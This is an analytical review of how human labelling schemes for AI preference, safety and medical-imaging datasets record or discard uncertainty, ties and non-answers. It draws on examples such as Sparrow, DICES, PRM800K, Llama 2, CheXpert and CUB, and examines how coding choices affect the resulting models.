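The researchers compared five rules that might explain the coin flips. Each rule assumes that a person gives each patient a value $u$, by adding up points for age, drinking and number of dependents, and compares the values with a personal threshold $\lambda$, with some randomness in every choice. The researchers fitted each rule to 20 of a person's decisions and used it to predict the other 20. The table's third column counts how many of the 106 people had that rule among their two best fits. The last column gives the typical probability that the fitted rule assigned to the person's actual choices in the other 20 decisions. Guessing evenly among the three options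 would give 33%.

| Explanation | People flip the coin when | Top two for | Probability given to new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too similar | the two values differ by less than $\lambda$ | 52 | 43% |
| Both good | both values are above $\lambda$ | 45 | 44% |
| Both bad | both values are below $\lambda$ | 40 | 41% |
| One far better | the values differ by more than $\lambda$ | 23 | 41% |
| Conflicting reasons | neither patient is better by $\lambda$ on every feature | 3 | 39% |
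| Neural network | (no explanation) | 31 | 32% |

Among the rules, "too similar" was the best fit for the most people and "both good" predicted new decisions best, but the differences were small and no rule predicted people well. "Conflicting reasons" came last of the five on both measures. The neural network was the best fit for more people than any rule, but it had mostly memorised the first 20 decisions and typically did slightly worse than guessing on new ones.

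Another 132 people faced the same choices without the coin, and the researchers fitted the same rules to their answers. The "both good" rule fit best for only one of them, compared with 22 of the people who had the coin. Some people may think that way only when allowed to decline, or the model of forced choice may be wrong. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Choosing a coin flip also differs from answering "unsure" because the flip decides who gets the kidney. Someone who knows what she thinks of both patients might still choose it because it seems fair or because she doesn't want to be responsible for the outcome. None of the five rules accounts for those motives.

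Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used the same data to test whether language models could learn when people decline to choose. The nine models they first tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely chose to flip the coin. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. They then trained four smaller models on 3,960 of the human decisions. These models began to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip on more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped.

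Some of those misses were unavoidable, because people differ in when they flip and the models had data on the two patients but not on who was deciding. A reward model trained on pooled ratings would have the same problem.

### Preferences have no answer key

Shah and Zhou limit their rule to questions with exactly one correct answer, because the client must be able to identify wrong answers. McElfresh and colleagues could identify them only in attention checks, where one of the two patients was already dead. Of the first 150 people, 18 failed these checks, but the checks can't show whether someone should have skipped a close decision between two living patients.

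Preference pairs with an obvious winner can serve as test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) draws them from pairs where a reward model gives one answer a more than 99.99% probability of being preferred. In an experiment with 90 workers from the recruitment site Prolific, half got these test questions, and those who answered them all correctly earned a bonus worth half their base pay.

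Test pairs with an obvious winner can catch raters who aren't reading, but they can't teach raters when to skip. Double-or-nothing pay works because any question might be a test. If every test pair has an obvious winner, a rater who sees two closely matched answers can infer that the pair isn't a test, and guess without risking her bonus. Choosing test pairs with a reward model may also repeat the model's mistakes. If it has learned to favour long answers, some test pairs will reward raters for wrongly picking the longer one.

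Ding and Zhou suggest a payment that needs no answer key. A rater gets 1 if her label matches the majority's, 0 if it doesn't, and $T$ for "unsure". This works for factual questions if the majority is usually right, but for preferences it pays raters to predict each other's answers. Suppose $T$ is two thirds and a rater is certain that answer A is better, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will pick B. She expects 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.67 for "unsure", so she presses "unsure", and the client records her firm preference as a non-answer.

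The client could instead compare a rater's choices with an expert's or with the rater's own earlier choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares these two methods for preference data with no correct answers. The second is cheap, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. If the client pays for consistency, a rater who finds two answers equally good also has a reason to adopt a rule like that.

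Ties also cause a problem for any rule that pays raters for choosing "unsure" and penalizes wrong choices. A rater who judges two answers equally good can't be confident that either is the "correct" one, so she skips to protect her bonus, and the client never learns that she found them equal. A separate tie button would help only if the client could also identify which test pairs were truly tied.

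Double or nothing can still be used for the factual parts of a preference task. A client could pay raters this way for judging whether a reply about ibuprofen contains a false claim, and pay a flat fee for judging which reply is kinder. She would have to pay a pharmacist to label a random sample of the claims, including difficult ones, for use as test questions. Otherwise, raters would soon learn that they could guess on anything hard.

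## What preference and safety datasets record, and what they discard

AI developers have published many of their labelling schemes, so we can check how each one handles a rater who doesn't know the answer. A dataset can lose this information when the rater responds, if one button covers several states, or later, if developers merge or delete labels when turning them into training targets.

### Deleting "cannot compare" and "unsure"

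In their experiments on games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues kept ties and left out only the pairs that raters marked "cannot compare." Leaving out a pair makes sense when the rater has no estimate of which clip is better. But because the researchers didn't store those pairs in their database, nobody can use it to find out how many there were or which clips confused people.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) followed the same rule with clips of about 1.7 seconds from nine games. In most of the experiments, a program with access to the game's true score replaced the human rater. The program could return a tie, but it always had the facts it needed, so those experiments couldn't test how well the rule works for people who can't tell which clip is better.

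DeepMind used a finer scale for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave paid raters one of 23 rules at a time, such as a rule against offering financial advice. The rater tried to make Sparrow break the rule, then judged whether it had by choosing "definitely break", "probably break", "unsure", "probably follow" or "definitely follow".

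The rating buttons separate "probably not" from "I don't know", but the researchers dropped "unsure" and merged each "probably" with its "definitely". A rater who saw a 10% chance of a violation therefore produced the same training target as one who was certain there was none. If 10% of the "probably follow" conversations broke the rule, a model trained on those labels would learn to treat all of them as safe.

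Dropping "unsure" also affects Sparrow's best-known result, that it broke the targeted rule in 8% of these hostile conversations. Suppose raters had pressed "unsure" in 10% of them. The 8% would then apply only to the other 90%, and Manski's bounds would put the true rate between 7.2% and 17.2%. The "unsure" cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because Glaese and colleagues say that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

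Raters could also skip a task or a whole rule for the sake of their well-being, without penalty, and the researchers limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics. They collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming to have feelings and 546 for the rule against stereotypes. Training failed to reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers suggest that the smaller amount of data contributed to this, as did web searches that turned up convincing support for bad answers.

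For factual claims, Glaese and colleagues asked raters separately whether each response that came with evidence was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. A rater who found a claim about ibuprofen reasonable but the quoted web page irrelevant could answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. With a single question about accuracy, she would have had to call the claim true or false. Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported.

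A web page can support a false claim, so some of the researchers checked the facts themselves in 200 conversations, half with Sparrow and half with an earlier model. Their scale ran from "false" to "true" with "unsure" in the middle, and they again dropped the answers rated "unsure". They judged about 80% of the remaining Sparrow answers to be true or mostly true.

### Sixteen questions and one overall rating

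Google's DICES dataset keeps "unsure" as a value of its own. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller of the dataset's two parts, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each. The researchers then gave each person's view of each conversation an overall rating:

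1. If she answered "yes" to any question, the rating is "unsafe".
2. If she never answered "yes" but answered "unsure" at least once, it is "unsure".
3. If she answered "no" to everything, it is "safe".

After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 36,400 overall ratings remained. Just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The 6% figure doesn't measure how often raters pressed "unsure". It leaves out anyone who was unsure about misinformation but certain there was hate speech, because her single "yes" made the whole rating "unsafe". It also combines answers to 16 questions. Among ratings without a "yes", about 9% contained an "unsure". If doubts on different questions were independent, a chance of only about 0.6% of pressing "unsure" on each question would produce that 9%.

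The choice of coding rule can't matter much here, because counting every "unsure" as "unsafe" would raise the unsafe share from 33% to 39%. The difference between these raters and Google's safety experts was much larger. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that most of the raters had called safe, and 4% went the other way. Some raters may have missed a problem without realising it, in which case an "unsure" button couldn't have helped. Others may have had a different standard, and Aroyo and colleagues built the dataset to study such differences rather than to remove them.

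DICES also has a rare safeguard against confusing ignorance with ambiguity. Before the safety questions, raters reported whether the conversation was in English, whether they could understand it and whether they were familiar with the topic. The overall rating doesn't use these answers, but they are in the published data, so a researcher can check which raters answered "unsure". If they are mostly people who don't know the topic, she needs different raters. If people who know the topic are unsure just as often, that would suggest the conversation itself is unclear.

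The quality checks may have removed some honest "unsure" answers. One sign of poor work was giving every conversation the same label, so a rater who chose "unsure" every time because she couldn't judge would have failed that check.

### What "neutral" means in PRM800K

OpenAI's PRM800K contains about 800,000 labels for individual steps in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the dataset to train a reward model that scores each step instead of only the final answer.

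The main text of the *PRM800K* paper describes "neutral" as a sign of ambiguity, for steps that are subtly misleading or poor but technically valid, but the labelling instructions in the appendix define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution. In the repository's example, a step that only restates the problem gets a neutral label. A labeller who followed the instructions and chose "neutral" had therefore judged the step correct but unhelpful, so it would be wrong to treat her label as "unsure" or code it as a 50% chance of an error.

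Real non-answers have separate codes. Labellers could flag a step they didn't know how to label, which they rarely did. They could also report the whole problem as broken ("bad_problem") or move on because they were stuck ("give_up"). The "bad_problem" code is useful because a better labeller can't fix a broken problem. "Give_up" is less precise, since it covers problems that took too long and instructions that weren't clear.

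Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels and trained on about 800,000, leaving out quality-control items and steps where a labeller couldn't complete the task. They published the full set, so anyone can count the problems labellers gave up on. The pairs that Christiano and colleagues deleted can't be recovered this way.

The flag may have been rare because these labellers seldom lacked the knowledge to judge. They had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening test, and they could see the correct final answer while they worked. The scheme gave them no way to express a weak estimate, so a labeller who thought a step was probably wrong had to mark it negative or flag it.

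Lightman and colleagues put off deciding how to count "neutral" until they used the reward model. The model predicts all three labels, and a solution's score is the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the steps' probabilities. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gives each one a 90% chance of being positive, 8% of being neutral and 2% of being negative. If "neutral" counts as correct, the score is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. If it counts as incorrect, the score is $0.90^{10}$, or 35%. A developer who keeps the three labels can try both rules without paying for new labels.

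### Choosing a side when unsure

When Meta trained the chatbot version of Llama 2, raters compared pairs of responses more than 1.4 million times, according to *Llama 2* (2023). They had to pick one response from each pair, even if they were unsure, and then say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option could mean that a rater saw a tiny difference, found the responses equal, couldn't rank them or didn't understand the subject.

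All of these raters still had to name a winner, and Meta trained on that choice. If $d$ is the chosen response's lead in score and $m$ is a margin that depends on the strength of the preference, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

A larger margin makes the model put the two scores further apart before the loss becomes small. Meta used large margins for clear preferences and small ones for weak preferences.

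The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d-m) - 1$. When the two responses have equal scores, the slope is −0.73 for a preference with a margin of 1 and −0.5 for one with no margin. An "unsure" label therefore still raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, about two thirds as strongly as a clear preference does. Coding the pair as a tie at 0.5, or dropping it, would leave equal scores unchanged.

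Meta's own tests suggest that choices labelled "negligibly better / unsure" contained little information. On new safety comparisons, its safety reward model agreed with raters 94% of the time when they had answered "significantly better" and 55% of the time when they had answered "negligibly better / unsure". For helpfulness, the figures were 81% and 55%. Chance agreement would be 50%. Meta attributes the low agreement on similar responses to raters' subjectivity and their reliance on small details. Guessing by unsure raters would produce the same result, and because the label covers both negligible differences and uncertainty, nobody can tell from the data how much each contributed.

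For safety comparisons, unlike helpfulness comparisons, Meta also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, which recording only the preferred response would not have shown. But Meta excluded every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer one. Some of those raters may have made mistakes, but others may have found the unsafe response much more helpful, and excluding their choices removed the cases in which helpfulness and safety conflicted.

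For Llama 3, Meta stopped using the margin because, according to Lambert, it helped less at larger scale. Meta also discarded pairs that raters had judged to be similar, which had previously counted as full wins, and kept only those where one response was "better" or "significantly better". This removes many guesses, but it also removes near-ties that could have stopped the model from rewarding irrelevant features such as length. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to ignore the strength of a preference and record only which response won.

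In NVIDIA's HelpSteer (2023), raters score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than having to choose between responses. Later releases added direct comparisons. Separate scores suit responses that are incomparable overall, since one can score higher on correctness and the other on coherence. But they don't distinguish ignorance from a middling judgment. A 2 for correctness could come from a pharmacist who found the reply half right or from a lay rater who had no idea, just as people with no opinion chose the middle answer in the British survey.

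### Both bad and both good

If two chatbots both recommend a dangerous dose, a rater may want to say that neither response is acceptable. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the responses of two anonymous chatbots, has one button for "tie" and another for "both are bad". But the ranking code its operators published counted either answer as half a win for each chatbot. That is reasonable for a ranking, because neither chatbot beat the other, but a developer who trained a reward model on those half-wins would lose the information that both responses were poor.

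Glaese and colleagues had a better rule for training. When a rater marked all the responses as bad, they treated her answer as a choice for an imaginary extra response with a score of zero, which is about the average score. If the real responses have scores $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the model's probability of this choice is

$$P(\text{all bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots}$$

If two responses each score 1, the probability of a "both bad" label is 16%. If both scores fall to −2, it is 79%. Training on that label therefore lowers both scores, whereas training on a tie would leave them unchanged.

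This rule works only if "all bad" is a verdict. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) combines "both bad" and "cannot judge" into one option. The study tests whether misleading hints make language models abandon correct answers. To check the automatic scoring, the researchers had people compare 1,500 pairs of responses and choose "A", "B", "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". People chose "tie" for 36.5% of the pairs and the combined option for 8.3%, and the researchers counted either answer as half a win for each side.

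No coding rule suits both meanings of the merged option, "both answers are wrong" and "I can't judge". Giving each model half a win is fair when both answers are wrong, but it treats "I can't judge" as evidence that the models are equally good. Lowering both models' scores would also be fair when both answers are wrong, but it would penalize models for good answers that the rater didn't understand.

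The merged button probably did little harm in this audit. The raters had degrees in science or engineering and could see the correct answer, so they should rarely have been unable to judge. On the four measures where they used the button, their labels matched the automatic ones for 97% to 99.6% of pairs. The labels would have disagreed whenever a rater couldn't judge a pair in which the automatic scorer had found a winner, so there can't have been many such cases. The same button would be much riskier if lay raters had to judge medical advice without a reference answer.

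Raters may also find several responses good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a study in Malaysia that let 20 people select more than one acceptable response. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and they most often selected several responses. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had majority support. A developer who recorded only the most popular response would have treated the others as rejected.

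The sample is small, and with three raters a majority is only two people. A rater who selects two responses may accept both but clearly prefer one, so a developer who coded her answer as a tie would erase that preference.

### The schemes side by side

The third column lists states that a reader of the training data can't tell apart, because annotators use the same button for them or because the developer merged them afterwards.

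| Scheme | Options | States that become indistinguishable | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues; Ibarz and colleagues | A, B, equal, cannot compare | Ignorance and incomparability | Equal is 0.5; "cannot compare" goes |
| Sparrow, rules | Definitely or probably break, unsure, probably or definitely follow | "Probably not" and "certainly not" | Break or follow; "unsure" goes |
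| Sparrow, preferences | Best response, all bad, sometimes tie | Real preferences and guesses | All bad lowers every score; a tie splits the target evenly |
| DICES | Yes, no or unsure to 16 questions | Ignorance, balanced evidence and weak estimates | One "yes" means unsafe; otherwise one "unsure" means unsure |
| *PRM800K* | Positive, neutral, negative, flag, bad problem, give up | Lack of time and unclear instructions | "Neutral" stays open; unfinished labels go |
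| *Llama 2* | A or B, with four strengths | Tiny preferences, ties, incomparability and ignorance | The chosen response wins, by a margin |
| Llama 3 | A or B, with strengths | Everything below "better" | Weak preferences go |
| HelpSteer (2023) | 0 to 4 on five qualities | Middling quality and ignorance | The score is the target |
| Chatbot Arena | A, B, tie, both bad | Two good and two bad responses | Half a win each |
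| Sun and colleagues | A, B, tie, both bad / cannot judge | Ties, two wrong answers and ignorance | Half a win each |
| *Hidden Consensus* | One or more responses | Equal responses and unequal but acceptable ones | Keep every response with majority support |

None of these schemes has raters give a probability, and only Sparrow's rule ratings include both "probably not" and "unsure" as separate options. The newer schemes aren't clearly better on this point. For example, Sun and colleagues merge two states that Christiano and colleagues could have kept apart nine years earlier.

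### From what was lost to how much it mattered

A table like this can't show how often raters were in each state. The "cannot compare" pairs that Christiano and colleagues deleted could have been 1% of the total or 30%. The table also can't show whether a better scheme would have produced a better model. Finding that out requires training experiments on the same items under different rules.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure part of the problem in existing data. They argue that "measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation", meaning developers should check whether a response expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. For datasets that don't record non-answers, they propose looking for people who contradict themselves.

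They began with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They also report that every such case involving generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definition, which depends on whether the content gives any plausible basis for a preference.

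The rate of such contradictions depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In the main analysis of PRISM, 20% of pairs of near-identical items (136 of 683) had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, the figure is 55% (24,138 of 43,933).

Their most cited result comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of 150 prompts with 100 ratings each. People rated how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The filter works as follows:

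1. Three language models assign the prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers keep only the assignments on which all three agree.
2. For each rater and each theme in which she rated at least five prompts, they calculate the variance of her ratings.
3. They divide it by the average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general.
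4. They split the raters at the median ratio.
5. They repeatedly draw five raters and take a majority vote on whether each prompt scores above 50, first from all raters and then from each half.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive, so it isn't random noise.

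But the filter measures how much a rater's scores vary within a topic compared with random sets of her scores, not whether she contradicts herself. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about drugs 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a harmless question to a dangerous request, and another gives all five 80. If random sets of the first rater's scores vary about as much, her ratio is 1, while the second rater's is 0. The filter would discard the rater who told the prompts apart and keep the one who reacted only to the topic. This is a serious problem for PluriHarms, which deliberately includes prompts from across the whole range of harm. It could also explain part of the 13-point difference, since a rater who scores everything on a worrying topic as harmful will look both consistent and strict.

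The size of the effect is uncertain too. An appendix reports 17 prompts that flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 that flip when only the inconsistent half votes. The first count is 11.3% of the 150 prompts and the two together are 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them or use a smaller base. If it combines them, it includes prompts that flipped when the consistent raters were removed. The paper's discussion also attributes the flips to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the filter removes half of all annotators. And because PluriHarms targets borderline cases on which people disagree, its verdicts should flip more easily than those in most datasets.

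A simpler test in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and compared each person's two ratings. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for a question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Three pairs are very few, and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent, but differences this large are hard to explain as careful judgement.

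The reactor prompts were worded technically, which suggests that some people didn't understand them, but the ratings aren't enough to confirm this. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

She can find contradictions in her data cheaply by showing raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. To find out whether the contradictions come from people who would rather not have answered, she could give a random half of the raters an "unsure" button. If they press it on the same items where the other half contradict themselves, the original scheme was probably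 recording guesses as firm judgments.

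## Training image classifiers on "uncertain" labels

Medical images are well suited to testing how a model changes depending on how "uncertain" labels are coded, because radiologists often hedge about a finding in their reports, and other radiologists can later judge from the same images whether it is there.

### Five codings of one label

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, ran such a test on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Nobody labelled the training images by hand. Instead, a program searched the summary of each radiologist's report for 14 labels, most of them diseases or abnormalities, and used fixed rules to sort each one into four states:

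- **Present**, as in "moderate bilateral effusions".
- **Absent**, as in "no evidence of pulmonary edema".
- **Uncertain**, as in "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema".
- **Not mentioned**.

For some findings, "uncertain" was a common label. The program marked atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) as uncertain in just under 16% of studies and as present in about the same share. It marked consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) as uncertain in 12.8% of studies and as present in only 6.8%.

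The researchers trained the same kind of network with five codings:

1. **Ignore** leaves the uncertain labels out of the loss.
2. **All zeros** counts them as "no".
3. **All ones** counts them as "yes".
4. **Self-training** first trains a model with the uncertain labels left out, then replaces each of them with that model's predicted probability and trains on the result.
5. **Separate class** has the model predict "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as three outcomes. At test time, the researchers discard "uncertain" and rescale the other two probabilities to add up to one.

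They compared the models on 200 further studies that three radiologists had judged from the images. The scores below give the probability that a model rates a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Coding | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Fluid in the lungs | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
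| All zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| All ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Separate class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Coding uncertain labels as "yes" worked best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation. Coding them as "no" worked worst for atelectasis. Irvin and colleagues infer that radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" usually meant that it was the most likely explanation. Reports often mention both findings together, as in "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program then marks both as uncertain. When the expert panel looked at such images, it often found atelectasis and no consolidation. If the inference is right, the "uncertain" label tended to mean "probably yes" for atelectasis and "probably not" for consolidation.

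### How strong is the inference?

With only 200 cases, the margins of error are wide. For atelectasis, the 95% intervals run from 0.806 to 0.910 for "yes" and from 0.751 to 0.872 for "no". The difference could still be real despite the overlap, because both models judged the same X-rays, and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A test that accounts for this found the difference significant ($p = 0.03$). But the researchers compared the best of five codings with the worst, which makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. For consolidation, even the best and worst codings did not differ significantly.

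The consolidation scores suggest at most that "yes" was the wrong reading of the uncertain labels, and they don't show that "no" was the right one. *CheXpert* describes "no" as the best coding for consolidation, but in the paper's results it came fourth of five, just behind leaving the uncertain labels out.

Coding "uncertain" as "yes" could do more damage for consolidation than for atelectasis even if "uncertain" meant the same for both. Uncertain cases made up 65% of the resulting "yes" labels for consolidation, compared with 50% for atelectasis. If an uncertain finding was really there 40% of the time in both cases, and all the definite labels were correct, then 39% of the "yes" labels for consolidation would be wrong, compared with 30% for atelectasis.

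Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, later trained new models with the "yes" and "no" codings and tested them on 500 other studies. "Yes" again did better for atelectasis, by 0.75 to 0.70, but only by 0.77 to 0.76 when they used a newer program to read the reports. They didn't test consolidation because it was too rare in the 500 studies.

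The choice of coding had the largest effect on a finding that the first comparison had left out, a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. Coding "uncertain" as "no" gave a score of 0.69, while coding it as "yes" gave 0.30, far worse than guessing. For most findings in both experiments, though, the choice changed the score by only a few hundredths.

For an enlarged heart, treating "uncertain" as a separate class worked best, and significantly better than ignoring the uncertain labels. Many of the uncertain cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a model that never sees borderline cases in training may handle them badly. But the program also used the "uncertain" label when a report called the heart "stable", which a radiologist could write about a normal heart or an enlarged one. In those cases the radiologist may have had no doubt, and the label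 was "uncertain" only because the report didn't say whether the heart was enlarged.

### The experts' own doubts

For each finding, the radiologists who judged the 200 validation images could choose "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". This let them record "probably not", which wasn't an option in the training labels. Irvin and colleagues then counted "uncertain likely" as present and "uncertain unlikely" as absent, and took a majority vote.

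As with Sparrow's labels, merging the experts' answers removes the record of how sure each one was. If two radiologists leaned against atelectasis and one was sure it was present, the answer key records it as absent. The scores therefore can't show whether the codings differed mainly on images that the experts also found doubtful, where models trained on hedged reports might differ most.

The panel's verdict may also be wrong about the patient, since the radiologists had no medical history or earlier X-rays. It is still far better evidence than anyone has for a preference, because the panel answered the same factual question without seeing the hedged report.

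### Findings the report never mentions

All five codings concern "uncertain", but the program's fourth state, "not mentioned", was also a non-answer. The training formulas in *CheXpert* allow only "yes", "no" and "uncertain". In the published counts, these three labels add up to 187,641 studies for every finding, so the "no" column must include studies that don't mention the finding.

A disease that a report doesn't mention is often absent, since radiologists don't list every disease a patient lacks. But Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, found many exceptions in the 500 test studies. Radiologists who looked at the images saw an enlarged heart in 151 of them. In 101 of those, a radiologist who read only the report summary had marked it absent or left it blank. The researchers explain that in intensive care, where patients have one X-ray after another, doctors often don't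 mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. These labels are missing not at random, and coding them as "no" trains the model to classify enlarged hearts in very sick patients as normal.

The labelling instructions also caused some of the gaps. Readers of the reports had to mark only the most specific finding and leave the broader category blank. When a report described an enlarged heart, they left the broader category that includes it blank, and the blank became a "no". For that category, 223 of the 253 positive images had a negative report label.

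*VisualCheXbert* tries to fix this by training a language model to predict, from the report's text, what an image classifier would find in the X-ray. When Jain, Smit and colleagues trained new image models on its labels, the atelectasis score rose to 0.84, a bigger gain than they got from switching "uncertain" between "no" and "yes". The method changed every kind of label, so we can't attribute the whole gain to its treatment of blanks. Its last step also used expert labels from the same 500 studies, which may have inflated the result.

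### Targets taken from the wording

If 45% of the uncertain cases have the finding, the best single target for them is 0.45. A developer who knew what each hedge meant could do better by giving "probably" a higher target than "cannot exclude".

In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) estimated the probabilities that hedging phrases express. They had four language models pick the more certain sentence from pairs of hedged sentences, and used the results to rank the phrases. Two radiologists then assigned probabilities to the lowest phrase, "less likely" (17%), and the highest, "most likely" (84%), which set the scale for the phrases in between. Six doctors agreed with the ranking on an average of 78% of a sample of phrase pairs.

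On this scale, hedged mentions of atelectasis averaged 54% and those of consolidation 45%. The difference is in the direction Irvin and colleagues inferred, but both averages are close to 50%, and individual mentions of atelectasis ranged from 15% to 88%. Coding them all the same way discards most of what the radiologists wrote.

The comparison may understate the difference between the two findings. The researchers hid the name of the finding from the language models so that the models would rate only the wording. The models should therefore give both findings in "atelectasis versus consolidation" about the same number, even if every radiologist knows that the first is more likely.

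Pham, Le and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt at softer targets in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*. They replaced each "uncertain" label with a random number close to 1 or close to 0, regardless of the radiology report's wording. Their average score on the 200 *CheXpert* validation studies was 0.940, compared with 0.895 for the best of the original five codings. But they also combined six models and trained them on the relationships between diseases, so this comparison doesn't show how much the softer targets helped.

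Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, did use the wording. They gave each mention a score $u$ from −3 (definitely absent) to 3 (definitely present). Their formula for the training target simplifies to

$$y = 0.5 + 0.2085\,u$$

A moderately confident "yes" becomes 0.71, a moderately confident "no" becomes 0.29, and a fully ambiguous mention becomes 0.5. "Probably not" gets its own target, but the number comes from the formula rather than from how often such findings are actually present.

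Definite findings get targets of 1.125 and −0.125, which aren't probabilities. Since the slope of the loss is $p - y$, a target of 1.125 keeps pushing the score upwards however confident the model already is. That may help the model rank images, but it makes the output harder to read as a probability.

The model beat nine others on 13 of 14 findings, often by about one percentage point. When the researchers tested its parts separately, the new loss contributed the most. However, the test labels also appear to come from reports, so the model may have become better at predicting what a radiologist would write without becoming better at detecting disease. Doctors also differ in how readily they hedge. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, warns that cautious radiologists may label a finding "uncertain" when others would call it positive.

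### Hidden features in bird photographs

In X-ray reports, a program has to guess how sure the radiologist was. For CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, workers reported their own certainty. One worker per photograph recorded which of 312 features the bird had, such as a curved beak, along with a certainty code. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) lists the codes as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". "Not visible" is an unusually clear non-answer because it includes the reason the worker couldn't judge the feature.

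Standard preprocessing removes the information about whether a feature was visible in each photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced a procedure that takes a majority vote on each feature within a species and gives every photograph of that species the same labels. The procedure keeps 112 features, and the paper's models are trained without the visibility codes. If most cardinals in the collection have visible red wings, a photograph of only a cardinal's head is also labeled "red wings".

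A species label can describe a feature that the bird probably has but that the photograph doesn't show. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels matched the workers' own labels for only about 82% of features. Keeping only the "definitely" answers raised this to just 84%, so hesitant workers weren't the main cause of the mismatch. A model can exceed 82% on the species labels only by predicting features that the workers didn't see. The paper also found that a model that looked at one small patch of the image at a time used the head as evidence about the wings and tail.

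Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied how models trained only on labels given with full certainty handle uncertain ones. Their models predict a bird's features, then use them to name the species. A person can correct a feature, and the model updates its answer. The correction is usually "yes" or "no", but here it could also be a probability, such as 70%.

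They began with an artificial task in which models counted the ones among ten handwritten digits and the researchers set the amount of uncertainty. Models trained on certain labels benefited much less from corrections when the corrections were uncertain. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since "70%" contains less information than "yes". But part of it came from the training, because models trained on moderately uncertain labels handled uncertain corrections better, although too much uncertainty in training did harm.

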